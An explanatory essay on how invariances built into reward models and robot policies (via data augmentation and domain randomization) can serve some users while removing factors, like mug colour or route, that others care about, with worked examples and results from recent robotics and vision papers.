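# Invariances in reward learning when users care about different things

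## Invariances, nuisance factors and who chooses them

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what people want from their judgments or behaviour, so that nobody has to write the objective by hand. Engineers use them to train robots and language models. Much of the work is deciding which differences between situations should not affect the result. For example, a kitchen robot should handle a request the same way at noon and under a lamp at night, but it may well fail to do so if it has only practised at noon.

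A *factor* is any single aspect of a situation that can vary, such as the colour of a mug, the direction of its handle, the route of a robot arm or the lighting. When a model's output stays the same while a factor changes, the model has an *invariance* to that factor. Designers usually build in the same invariances for every customer, before the system reaches anyone's home. This works well for lighting, but less well for a factor that one customer never notices and another cares about a great deal.

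### Relevant to whom?

We can define an invariance without referring to any person. A model m is invariant to a factor f if m(x[f→v]) = m(x) for every situation x and every value v, where x[f→v] is a copy of x in which f has the value v and everything else is unchanged. A situation may be one camera image or a whole recording of a robot at work. An engineer can check this invariance by running the model.

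Whether the invariance is desirable is a separate question, and the answer depends on the user. Let R_u be the reward function that correctly describes the preferences of user u. A factor f is a *nuisance factor* for u if R_u does not change with f, and a *signal factor* for u if it does. Both terms describe a relation between a factor and a person, so "colour is a nuisance factor" is incomplete unless we say for whom. Robotics papers mostly write "task-irrelevant", which leaves out the user. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), whether a change is irrelevant depends on the end user's own reward. For example, one user may treat a glass mug like any other mug, while another may not consider it a mug at all.

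A model can go wrong for a user in two ways. It can be invariant to a factor the user cares about (a *wrongly imposed invariance*), or it can respond to a factor the user does not care about (a *missing invariance*).

Suppose three users make the same request, "put a mug on the table". Several mugs stand on a counter, and an open laptop lies between the counter and the free end of the table. User A wants the blue mug and cares about nothing else. User B accepts any mug as long as the handle ends up pointing right, where B can reach it. User C cares only about the route, because a full mug should not pass over the laptop. None of them cares whether the ceiling light is on.

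| Factor | User A | User B | User C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug colour | signal | nuisance | nuisance |
| Handle direction | nuisance | signal | nuisance |
| Route past the laptop | nuisance | nuisance | signal |
| Lighting | nuisance | nuisance | nuisance |

A column of this table, written as ones and zeros, is a *relevance mask*, a list of which parts of the input matter to a given user. User A's mask is (1, 0, 0, 0).

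The four factors appear in different parts of the data. A single photograph shows the colour of the mug. The handle direction that B cares about is defined only once the mug is down, and the route is defined only over a period of time. A reward model that scores a photograph of the finished table is therefore invariant to the route before training starts, and feedback from C cannot change that.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

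Few people can put a number on how well a robot delivered a mug, but most can say which of two deliveries they liked better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on such comparisons. They asked people to choose between pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then fitted a neural network to the choices. Such a network is a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour or text by how much a person would want it.

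The step from scores to choices uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If item i has score r_i and item j has score r_j, the probability that a person prefers i is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to its steps. When two clips have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same formula as the standard one for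 language models, and points out that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction because only differences count.

Suppose two recordings are identical except that the mug is blue in one and red in the other. The second is a *counterfactual example*, a copy of a situation with one factor changed. A reward model that is invariant to colour must give both recordings the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance that the user picks either one. Its loss on the pair is log 2, about 0.69, whichever the user picks. If the invariance is fixed in the model and user A always picks blue, the loss stays at 0.69 even after training on a thousand more of A's answers.

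Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, and counted that as half a vote for each. The loss on a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, so repeated ties on pairs that differ only in lighting directly train the model to be invariant to lighting. For user B, the blue and red pair is also a tie. Real answers are noisier, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one response in ten is random.

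Some newer reward models predict a preference without scoring each option separately. *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, takes in both videos at once and predicts which one is preferred. On unfamiliar data, this raised a measure of how well the model ranks recordings to 0.655, compared with 0.325 when using a Bradley–Terry loss.

### Learning a policy from demonstrations

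A *policy* maps what a robot observes to what it does next. One can train it against a learned reward, or skip the reward and copy a person. In the second method, behaviour cloning, somebody steers the robot through the task by remote control, and the recording pairs each observation o_t with the action a_t that the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy π until its predictions come close to those actions. In the simplest version it minimizes

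$$\sum_t \lVert \pi(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

*LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes a widely used open-source software library, lists as an advantage of behaviour cloning that nobody has to design a reward. It adds that recent methods learn a distribution over actions, because people do the same thing in several ways. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents behaviour cloning alongside inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward function from the same demonstrations.

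With behavioural cloning, the robot learns a user's preference only from what the demonstrator did. User A's recordings all show the arm taking the blue mug. If the blue mug was also always the nearest, the recordings do not show whether A cares about colour or distance.

### How training creates an invariance

Reward models and policies both learn by fitting answers to inputs, so an engineer can create an invariance by choosing the examples. *Data augmentation* takes a training example (x, y), changes one factor in x, keeps y, and adds the result to the training set. Once the same y has appeared with blue, red and green mugs, colour no longer helps to predict the answer, and the function with the lowest error doesn't use it. *Domain randomization* does the same in a simulator by choosing the factor's value at random for every scene. Both methods assume that y is still the right answer after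 the change. If user A preferred the blue mug in a comparison, swapping the two mugs' colours and keeping the label produces a false example.

Domain randomization became well known through an experiment on locating objects. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to find objects on a real table using only crude simulated images. For each image, they randomized the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot, the number and position of the lights, and the position and angle of the camera, and they added up to ten random distractor objects. The textures were unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. The label was the object's true position. On real webcam images the networks were accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot using two of them picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

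The object's position also varied at random in that experiment, but the network did not become insensitive to position, because the label changed with it. Randomizing a factor creates an invariance only if the label stays the same. The invariance also covered only the kinds and range of variation seen in training. Performance fell clearly with fewer than 1,000 textures, and when Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of training, the average error in scenes with distractors rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

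Their networks received the size and shape of the target object but not its colour. Leaving out colour is correct for locating the object, whoever asks, but the same network cannot identify which object user A wants if that choice depends on colour.

Robot builders now apply the idea to real recordings. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) find the robot and the task objects in each recording, keep those pixels unchanged, and generate a new room or work surface around them, consistently across four cameras. The recorded actions stay the same. They replaced half of their real demonstrations with altered ones for three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. In 150 trials per condition, success rose from 18.0% to 45.3% with unfamiliar objects in the scene, and from 50.7% to 67.3% on a steel surface. In the original setting it rose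 from 66.7% to 76.7%, although success on the cup task fell from 86% to 72%. That drop is hard to interpret because they trained only one model per task and recipe.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, write the operation as a formula:

$$I_{\text{aug}} = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot I_{\text{bg}}.$$

Here I is the recorded image, I_bg is a generated background, and M is a mask that is one for pixels to keep and zero for pixels to replace. A person draws boxes around the relevant things in one frame per task, and software carries the boxes over to the other frames.

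Suppose the demonstrations come from user C, who steers the arm around the laptop, and the annotator draws boxes around only the arm and the mug. The formula then paints over the laptop but keeps the detour. In the altered recordings, the arm swings wide around bare wood, which weakens the link between the laptop and the detour that C's demonstrations were meant to convey. Wang and colleagues include task-relevant obstacles among the things to keep, so a careful annotator could have marked the laptop, but they would have needed to know that C steers around it.

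### Writing the list

In a simulator, the same decision is a table of settings. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) trains two-armed mobile robots entirely in simulated kitchens, and "put mug on table" is one of its 35 tasks. Object colour is a uniformly random mix of red, green and blue. The mug starts in one of twelve orientations. The robot's waypoints for approaching a target shift sideways at random, subject to a collision check. Light intensity varies over an eightfold range, and colour temperature takes one of seven values from 2,700 to 9,000 kelvin.

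All three users get what they want on lighting, but only B and C do on colour. The motion planner that produces the demonstrations works from positions and shapes, so the recorded actions don't depend on colour, and nothing in them leads the policy to prefer A's blue mug. Varying the handle's starting orientation doesn't make the policy invariant to it, because the planner chooses a new grasp when the orientation changes. B cares about where the handle ends up, but the task description only requires the robot to place the mug gently on the table. As for C, the policy learns from random waypoints that all clear paths are equally good, and a collision check prevents the robot from hitting the laptop but not from passing over it.

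Baik and Lee had good reason to randomize this much. A rival policy, fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task, completed 67.8% of the subgoals in the kitchen where they were recorded but 21.3% in a pantry, while the policy from simulation held up across both rooms and a real home. But they did not measure what each randomized factor contributed, so it is unknown how much performance would drop if object colour were no longer randomized.

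The list in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers background, lighting, distractors, table height and camera position, and the last two helped most. In *ReShoot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose among six kinds of edit, including changes to object colour. Teams usually test an entry by measuring whether the robot then succeeds more often in a new room. This is a sensible engineering test, but using an entry that changes a factor and keeps the answer also involves an easily missed assumption that R_u does not depend on that factor for any u who will ever use the robot. An invariance that enters a system this way, before deployment and for all users, is a *designer-fixed invariance*.

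An invariance can also outlast the task it was meant for. Engineers often reuse an *encoder*, the part of a model that turns raw input into the features on which a reward or a policy is built. If training has removed colour from those features, a reward model fitted later to A's comparisons cannot take colour into account. The lines in the settings file that randomize the lamps and the mugs look much alike, but randomizing the mugs means deciding that their colour doesn't matter without asking A.

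## Why one fixed list of invariances fails some users

Randomizing mug colour does not harm users B and C, but it takes away the only thing user A asked for. Whether a designer can write a list that harms nobody depends on how many people will use the system and how alike they are.

### The intersection

Let N_u be the set of nuisance factors of user u, and let L be the designer's list, meaning the factors to which the system is invariant for everyone. If L contains a factor outside N_u, then u cares about that factor and the invariance is wrongly imposed. The list is therefore harmless to u only if L ⊆ N_u, and harmless to everyone only if

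$$L \subseteq \bigcap_u N_u.$$

This is a modest standard. An empty list meets it, and leaves every user with missing invariances.

In the mug example, each user cares about a different one of the four factors and ignores the other three. A robot built for any one user could have three invariances, but a robot built for all of them can have only one, because lighting is the only factor they all ignore.

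A new user can remove factors from the intersection but never add any. To see how fast the intersection shrinks, suppose that each factor matters to each user independently with probability 0.1. Then a given factor is a nuisance for all n users with probability 0.9^n.

| Users | Chance that a factor is a nuisance for all of them | Factors that can be fixed, out of ten (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
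| 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

With 20 users, there is a 27% chance that each of the ten factors matters to at least one user, which leaves no factors on the shared list. Each user still ignores nine of the ten factors on average, so the loss comes entirely from using one list for all of them.

The harm from a fixed list adds up with each entry. A single entry that harms one user in ten may be acceptable if it lets the robot work in more kitchens. But if the designer fixes all ten factors, and users care about each one independently, the chance that a given user cares about none of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The other 65% of users lose at least one thing they care about.

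### Preferences cluster

The independence assumption is too pessimistic. People who care about one thing often share other preferences. If users fall into a few types, the intersection runs over types instead of individuals. Twenty users of four types would leave about 6.6 factors (10 × 0.9^4) instead of 1.2.

Surveys do find that users fall into types, but even a few types can be enough to rule out most of the invariances on a list. In *Designing age-friendly interfaces and wearable–environment integrations to enhance medication adherence*, a study of older adults' preferences, the chosen model had two classes, with 84.2% and 15.8% of the respondents. Godoy Junior, Mäkitie and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse preferences, different solutions*, asked 411 people with Parkinson's disease in Finland and Italy to choose between hypothetical systems for monitoring their symptoms at home. The systems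 differed in hours of monitoring per day, time spent on questionnaires, whether they recorded video in the home, and how long they would delay advanced symptoms. A statistical model that groups people by their pattern of choices gave four classes, and every attribute except questionnaire time had a significant effect in at least one of them.

Home video raised the estimated probability of accepting the system from 90% to 94% in a class of 32% of respondents, but cut it from 95% to 49% in a class of 11%. Video had no significant effect on average across all respondents, so a designer who looked only at the average would have put it on the list of invariances. Even questionnaire time may not belong on the list, since the smallest class had 45 people and a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

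A larger study found a similar pattern. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,576 people in China about vaccines that differed in effectiveness, length of protection, side effects and price. By their preferred estimate, only 29% of respondents considered all four. Respondents ignored price most often, but it still mattered to at least a third of them, so no attribute was irrelevant to everyone.

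These surveys may mislead in either direction. Researchers pick attributes that they expect people to care about, so pure nuisances such as lighting rarely appear. But a person who ignores an attribute in a survey may only be saving effort. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, tested this on 1,432 Australians who chose between pairs of health states with five attributes each. In some versions, two of the five attributes were the same in both states, which made the choice easier. The estimated share of people who considered every attribute was 22–28% in the harder versions and 28–54% in the easier ones. Since respondents were randomly assigned to versions, their preferences can hardly explain the gap. Some of the attributes that people skipped were signal factors for them, so a designer who infers N_u from such choices will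 make it too large.

### Two errors, unequal repairs

A designer who is unsure about a factor can make two mistakes, and one is much harder to undo. Let φ be the encoder and h_u the part of the reward model that learns from user u, so that the predicted reward is h_u(φ(x)). Suppose the encoder maps a scene with a red mug and the same scene with a blue mug to the same features:

$$\varphi(x_{\text{red}}) = \varphi(x_{\text{blue}}) \;\Rightarrow\; h_u(\varphi(x_{\text{red}})) = h_u(\varphi(x_{\text{blue}})) \quad \text{for every } h_u.$$

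Every reward built on this encoder gives the two scenes the same value. More answers from user A change h_A but can't restore the difference between red and blue, which the encoder has already removed. The only remedies are to retrain the encoder or to give the reward model another source of information about colour. Someone has to notice the problem first, and an engineer who looks only at the loss may conclude that A answers at random, because the loss on A's comparisons stays at chance level.

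If an invariance is missing from the list, the reward model still has all the information and can learn from user A's answers that the lamp doesn't matter, but it needs more answers to do so. Ten factors with two values each make 2^10 = 1,024 different situations, and without further assumptions each could have its own reward. If the model already has the right nine invariances, only two cases remain. The figure of 1,024 is a worst case, because if the reward is a sum with one term per factor, the model only has to learn ten weights from A's answers instead of one. But real factors often have many more than two values. One of the simulated environments that Peng and colleagues used has 29 object shapes and 81 colours, so a single object can have 2,349 versions.

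A designer can't solve the problem by dropping all invariances, because each new customer would then have to teach the robot about lighting, camera noise and wallpaper from the beginning. Few people would answer the hundreds of questions about mugs that this would take. Small samples also contain chance correlations. If the blue mug happened to be in better light in most of A's 20 comparisons, a model with no invariance to lighting may learn to reward brightness.

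In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) tested the effects of missing and surplus invariances using artificial images. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and altered them in known ways, such as by rotating or blurring them. They trained networks to recognise some objects under one set of alterations, froze the features, and fitted a new output layer for a second task. Accuracy on the second task was close to 100% when the training alterations included all of that task's alterations. It fell considerably when some were missing, and further as more were missing. Surplus invariances did not reduce accuracy.

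That last result may help explain why engineers tend to add invariances to their lists. But the extra invariances were safe in that case because a rotated banana is still a banana, so no alteration changed the right answer. In the terms used above, every invariance on the list was in the intersection.

Speicher and colleagues then broke that condition. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and pasted one of ten small objects onto each photograph at random. One network learned to classify these photographs, and so learned to ignore the objects. A second network learned the same task from photographs with nothing pasted on them. The researchers then froze both networks and fitted a new last layer to identify the pasted object. The first network reached an accuracy of 0.15, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing, while the second reached 0.56. If the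 same holds for mugs, randomizing their colour leaves user A worse off than never varying it. Speicher and colleagues also found that a network became noticeably more invariant even when the irrelevant objects appeared in only a few of its training images.

The harm is not always permanent. When Speicher and colleagues retrained whole networks instead of only the last layer, the advantage of starting with the right invariances shrank as the amount of new data grew. Data augmentation also seldom removes a factor completely. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) note that engineers could get full invariance to hue by converting every image to greyscale, but avoid this because many tasks need colour. In their experiments, augmentations that only sometimes hid a feature still let the network learn it. On photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, such augmentations gave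 94.3% accuracy on the digits, compared with 86.7% for standard expert-designed ones.

The claim that no later data can help therefore holds only when the frozen features are exactly equal. In practice they are often only nearly equal, which is better for user A. A reward model can then score blue higher by putting a very large weight on the small remaining difference, but the same weight magnifies any noise in that direction, so it takes many answers to distinguish the difference from the noise.

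### Evidence from computer vision

The idea that one set of invariances can't serve every purpose appeared in computer vision before robotics. It came out of contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels. The engineer makes two altered copies of each image, and training pulls their features together while pushing the features of different images apart. The choice of alterations decides what the encoder ignores, often before anyone knows what its users will need. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the example of telling red cars from yellow ones with an encoder that has learned to ignore colour. When they added rotated copies to the training of a standard encoder, its accuracy at identifying which of four orientations an image was in fell from 61.1% to 43.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the encoder still kept some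 information about orientation. Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) made the comparison across several tasks. Ericsson and Gouk trained three copies of the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and varied only how they altered the images. The spatial model learned from crops and mirror images. The appearance model learned from changes in colour, conversion to greyscale and blur. The default model learned from all of these, as was usual at the time. They then froze the networks and fitted linear models to their features. Some of their results are below, given as accuracy for flowers and objects, and as R² (the share of variation that the model explains) for the positions of points on a face and body.

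| Task | Spatial | Appearance | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming flower species | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Naming objects (Caltech101) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Locating facial landmarks (300W) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Estimating body pose | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The spatial model did far better than the appearance model on flowers and far worse on facial landmarks. On flowers, the appearance model did no better than an untrained network. Loss of colour information alone can't explain this, because the default model had also learned to ignore changes in colour, yet it did better on flowers than the spatial model. Much of the appearance model's failure must therefore come from training without crops. The landmark result is more convincing evidence that a learned invariance can hurt a task. Adding crops and mirror images to the appearance alterations lowered the landmark score from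 0.68 to 0.47, as one would expect if the encoder had learned to ignore the positions that the task asks for.

In a separate test, Ericsson and Gouk tried to recover the colour of objects in computer-generated images using only the frozen features. They reached an R² of 0.93 with the spatial model and 0.56 with the appearance model. For the colour of the spotlight, the scores were 0.91 and 0.22. Training had erased colour only in part, but these scores required a more flexible kind of model and 20,480 labelled images, which is more than User A will label.

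*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) warns that enforced invariance can be harmful in new domains and tasks, and describes a way to use altered copies as additional training examples without enforcing invariance to the alterations. *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) studies weather, where rain streaks and halos are what the user wants to measure. Its encoder has a separate branch for appearance and reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97% in classifying weather. MoCo-v3, a contrastive encoder, reached 91%. I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image and does not match altered copies, reached 87%. Invariance to chosen alterations therefore can't be the whole reason encoders lose information about appearance. The gaps are modest, and all three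 encoders kept a good deal of information about the weather.

### From tasks to people

These experiments compared tasks rather than users who want different answers to the same question. In an example of such a difference from Peng and colleagues, a factory has trained a robot to fetch apples when asked for fruit, but the robot's owner would be happy with any fruit. The formal part of the argument also applies to people, because for an encoder, a second user with a different reward is a second task. If two scenes have the same features, neither a botanist's labels nor user A's can separate them.

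The average loss from sharing one list of invariances is probably smaller across users than across vision tasks. Naming flowers and locating the corner of a mouth have little in common, but users A, B and C all need a robot that can find a mug, grip it and put it down, so most of what an encoder must keep is the same for all of them. None of the vision experiments measured this difference.

In other respects, people are harder to handle than vision tasks. A vision task often comes with thousands of labels, enough to recover information that training has partly erased, while a person may give only a few dozen answers. An engineer also knows in advance that landmark detection depends on position, but nobody tells the engineer that A cares about blue, and A may not think to mention it until the wrong mug arrives.

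Some personal factors are not in the image. *EgoAsk* (2026), which is about teaching household robots about a person's belongings, says a robot may need to know who owns an object, its emotional value and the role a particular user gives it. Two identical white mugs differ in an important way if one belonged to somebody's grandmother. A camera-based encoder gives them the same features however the engineer trains it, so keeping more visual detail would not help. The robot needs another kind of input, such as a record of which mug is which. Such factors also limit how much clustering can help, because no other user has a preference about that particular mug.

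### Blue or green, but not red

So far, each factor has been either a signal or a nuisance. Suppose user D is equally happy with a blue or a green mug but doesn't want a red one. Colour is then a signal factor for D, because the reward changes when the mug turns red, and a list of whole factors has to leave colour out. The list then omits the useful fact that blue and green are interchangeable for D. This is a *partial invariance*, which holds for some values of a factor but not for others.

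User A has one too. A wants the blue mug and doesn't care whether a rejected mug is red or green.

We can be more exact by starting from pairs of situations instead of factors. Call two situations equivalent for u if R_u gives them the same reward. This sorts all situations into groups, and a reward model for u needs to know only which group a situation belongs to. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues developed the general theory in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021). They proved that if a set of prediction tasks never distinguishes between members of the same group, a representation that records only the group is enough to do every task as well as possible. Such a representation can be much smaller. For example, recording 1,000 coin flips in order takes 1,000 bits, but if the order doesn't matter, it is enough to record the number of heads, which takes about six bits.

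With several users, an encoder may merge two situations only if they are equivalent for all of them. This is the intersection argument again, applied to values instead of whole factors:

| User | Groups of mug colours |
| --- | --- |
| A | {blue}, {green, red} |
| D | {blue, green}, {red} |
| Encoder for both | {blue}, {green}, {red} |

Each user distinguishes only two groups of colours, but no two of the three colours are equivalent for both users. A fourth colour that both reject, such as yellow, could still be treated as equivalent to red, so describing preferences by groups of colours sometimes preserves an invariance that a list of factors would lose. It also changes how an engineer should augment the data. Randomizing colour would be wrong for both users. For D, recolouring a blue mug green is safe but recolouring it red is not, while for A it is safe to swap red and green.

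Partial invariances can also depend on the rest of the scene. User C doesn't want a full mug to pass over the laptop, but may not mind where an empty one goes. So the route is a signal factor in some situations and a nuisance in others. A table with one entry per factor can't express this, but a rule about pairs of situations can, such as "two routes are equivalent if the mug is empty".

Continuous factors need more care. Suppose user B is equally happy with any handle direction within 20 degrees of pointing right. The training data has to represent this tolerance as a range around a fixed direction. The engineer can draw a new angle from that range for each copy and keep the label, but shouldn't turn the handle a little further from its current direction. If the model learned exact invariance to every 10-degree turn, it would also be invariant to eighteen in a row, which would leave the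 handle facing left. Tamkin and colleagues make the same observation about brightness, since repeated shifts eventually turn any image completely black or white.

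## Which invariances a designer can still fix for everyone

As more people use a system, they share fewer invariances, because they want different things. But much of a robot's work depends little on what users want. A user who wants the red bowl still needs a robot that can grasp bowls of any colour, and no user benefits if the robot fails with red bowls because it practised only on black ones.

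### Handling an object and choosing one

We can split a policy into a choice and a skill. Let o be what the robot observes, ℓ the instruction and u the user. The choice c_u picks a target object k, and the skill g turns the observation and the target into an action a:

$$k = c_u(o, \ell), \qquad a = g(o, k).$$

User A's choice depends on colour, because A wants the blue mug. The skill doesn't need to depend on it, because the gripper closes around a blue mug the same way as a red one. A designer can therefore make g invariant to colour for all users without consulting them, as long as c_u can still depend on colour. A new user may want something no earlier user wanted, but this doesn't change which grasps hold, so the list of invariances for g doesn't shrink as users are added.

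This is the best case for designer-fixed invariances. It is also practical, because a manufacturer can teach the skill with thousands of pooled recordings, add more through domain randomization, and use A's few answers to learn that A likes blue.

The case is weaker where appearance carries physical information. A hob that glows red is hot, and a metal bowl usually weighs more than a plastic one, so a skill that ignores these cues may put a mug on a hot hob or grip a bowl too loosely. The split also helps users B and C less, because their preferences concern how the robot moves and places the mug rather than which mug it takes. For them the skill needs another input, a = g(o, k, θ_u), where θ_u holds preferences such as the final angle of the handle or an area to keep clear. The designer can still make g invariant to colour and lighting, but not to θ_u.

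Most recent robot policies are a single network rather than two separate parts. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It has to learn from the same examples that colour doesn't matter for handling a bowl but may matter for choosing one.

### Recolouring and renaming

Kim and colleagues built ReShoot for robots that can handle a black bowl but not an otherwise identical red one. It starts from a recorded demonstration, which includes an instruction, the robot's actions and two videos, one from a fixed camera and one from the robot's wrist. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, captions the scene and changes one attribute in the caption, such as the bowl's colour. Software reduces every video frame to outlines. A video generator then uses the edited caption and the outlines to draw new videos in which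 the bowl changes colour but keeps its shape and place, and another model sharpens them. The vision-language model also rewrites the instruction to match the new caption, so "pick up the black bowl" might become "pick up the red metal bowl". The recorded actions stay the same in every frame.

Rewriting the instruction lets the new copy teach an invariance in the skill without teaching the same invariance in the choice. Suppose the recording shows a black bowl and the new copy shows a red one:

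| Instruction in the new copy | What the example teaches |
| --- | --- |
| "Pick up the bowl" (unchanged) | Colour does not matter for this request |
| "Pick up the black bowl" (unchanged) | The word "black" does not matter |
| "Pick up the red bowl" (renamed) | A request for red goes with a red bowl |

The movement is the same in every row, so each example teaches the robot to grasp red bowls the way it grasps black ones. Keeping the wording of the request is fine if it names no colour and the user has none in mind, but if it names a colour, the robot learns to ignore part of what people say.

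Renaming helps user A only if the request includes the word "blue", because the method ties colour to what a person asked for. In the mug example, A, B and C all said "put a mug on the table", so the instruction didn't include A's preference.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real robots and in simulation. Robot A had 43 demonstrations of moving a red cube to a tray, plus one redrawn copy of each with a blue cube and an instruction that named the colour. Robot B had 100 demonstrations of four placement tasks, such as putting a slipper on a shelf, all with black objects, plus seven copies of each redrawn in other colours. The simulated tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which repeats those tasks with changes to features such as the camera angle, the lighting and the instruction.

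| Test | Recordings only | With redrawn copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A, red cube | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Robot A, blue cube requested, red cube also present | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Robot B, black objects | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Robot B, recoloured objects | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Robot B's policy failed in all 40 trials once the colours changed, even though the objects had the same shapes and called for the same movements. This is good evidence that designers need to fix invariance to colour for everyone, since such a robot is no more useful to users who care about colour than to those who don't.

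Robot A's results are harder to interpret. The drop from 14 to 10 successes in 20 trials with the original red cube could easily be chance (p = 0.34), but 20 trials are too few to rule out a real decline. The rise from 0 to 9 successes in 21 trials is much less likely to be chance (p = 0.004), and in all nine the robot delivered the blue cube, as instructed. However, every training scene contained only one cube, so a policy could fit all the examples without using the colour word. Kim and colleagues also report no trials in which both cubes were on the table and the instruction named the red one, so a policy that simply favoured blue cubes would have scored just as well. Changing only the colour word in the instruction, with the same cubes on the table, would test whether the policy uses it.

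In simulation, half of the training samples came from redrawn recordings, and performance on the standard tasks barely fell. The gain on LIBERO-Plus was partly unexpected. Success rose by 22.5 points when the camera angle changed and by 12.1 points with noisy images, although no caption had mentioned either. Success did not improve when the lighting changed, the one factor that A, B and C all ignore.

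Areas without the edited object changed at least as much as the object itself. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which receives only outlines and fills in the rest of the picture. The extra changes make the policy more robust, but the caption is a poor record of which invariances the training creates. An engineer who asks for a new background but wants to keep the mug blue for A's sake may get a green mug.

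Mixed training lost more accuracy on changes to the instruction than on any other kind of change in LIBERO-Plus. Kim and colleagues explain that rewriting the instructions moved the training language away from the test's phrasing, though it also helped robot A respond to a new colour word. A policy trained only on redrawn recordings did much worse, scoring 77.0% on LIBERO, which they attribute partly to the rewritten wording and partly to the imperfect images. They did not train a policy on redrawn images with the original wording, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A simple precaution would be to replace only the colour word in each instruction.

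### Policies that ignore the request

Renaming relies on the policy using the words in its instruction, and some policies barely do, so they treat "the red bowl" and "the blue bowl" as the same request. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still made nearly the same movements. It also made the grasping motion when they removed the bottle.

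A robot may be skilled enough to pick up the right object and still choose the wrong one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes policies that pick objects common in their training data, whatever the instruction, and offers a correction that requires no new skill. The software predicts one action with the instruction and another without it, then amplifies the difference between them. If the camera image alone would lead the arm towards the black bowl, the amplified difference pulls it towards the bowl the user named. The correction can only amplify an effect the instruction already has, so it would not help a policy that responds identically to every instruction.

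### "Bring my cup"

Some choices are hard to put into words. A person who asks for "my cup" may mean the one with a chipped rim, standing among others of the same make. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) handle such requests by changing the policy's input instead of retraining the policy.

The user supplies about five photographs of the cup. When the request arrives, a detector finds everything in the camera image that could be a cup, and an encoder turns each candidate and each photograph into a list of features. Every photograph then votes for the candidate it most resembles:

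$$b^* = \arg\max_i \sum_{n=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\, i = \arg\max_j \cos(e_j, z_n) \right].$$

Here e_j holds the features of candidate j, z_n holds those of photograph n, and the cosine measures their similarity. The indicator 𝟙 is one when photograph n votes for candidate i and zero otherwise, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The software lays a half-transparent tint, such as red, over the winner and changes "my cup" to "the red cup". A tracker keeps the tint on the same object as the arm moves.

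Lee and colleagues have thus moved the choice out of the network, so the same policy serves every customer and only the photographs differ. But the method works only if the skill is invariant to colour, because the robot has to grasp a cup that looks red. The policies that failed on every recoloured object in the ReShoot experiments would probably also fail on a tinted one.

On a real robot arm with one personal object and two lookalikes, the method raised success at selecting the right object from 30.0% to 80.0%. On tasks that also involved moving the object, success rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. Other methods, which described the object in words or taught the model a new word for it, reached 40–45% on selection and about 30% on moving. With the new word, the underlying vision-language model recognised the object in more than 95% of test questions, but the robot still often reached for something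 else.

In one simulated task, picking up a particular pen holder, the robot's choice of object could be measured almost separately from its skill in handling it. With the tint and the new wording, the robot moved the correct pen holder in 89.2% of episodes, up from 10.5%, but it completed the task in only 60.3%. On the robot used for this task, 87% of the remaining failures happened with the correct object highlighted. A better grasp might have prevented these failures, but knowing more about the user would not have.

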